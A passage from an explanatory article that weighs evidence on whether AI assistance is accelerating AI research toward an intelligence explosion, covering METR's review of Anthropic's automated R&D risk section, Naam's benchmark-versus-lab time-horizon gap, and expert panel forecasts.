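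The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

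A single doubling of the pace is strong evidence that AI helps with research, but weak evidence that $r$ is above 1, because good tools can speed up a laboratory once without producing further gains. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising because each new model is better at research than the last, and one year of data isn't enough to show that. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where AI has improved most.

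AI models do less well on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. For the same models, Naam calculates that the 80% time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's own research tasks, and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. His comparison concerns the length of task that AI can manage, not the speed of progress, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate. But a laboratory whose agents often fail at longer tasks still needs people for much of its research, which limits how much AI can speed up the work.

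Naam could use hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### What the expert panel expected

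In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI research. It asked about measurable signs, such as programming scores and company valuations, to find out whether experts expected AI to drive its own improvement.

The programming forecast was less wrong than it looks, although GPT-5.2 beat it almost immediately. The set has only 15 problems, so the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving about two. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

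The median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise about 40% by the end of 2030, from $14.2 million to $20 million. That increase is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion this decade. But the median expert also gave an even chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. Companies that small could hardly be worth so much unless AI did nearly all their work.
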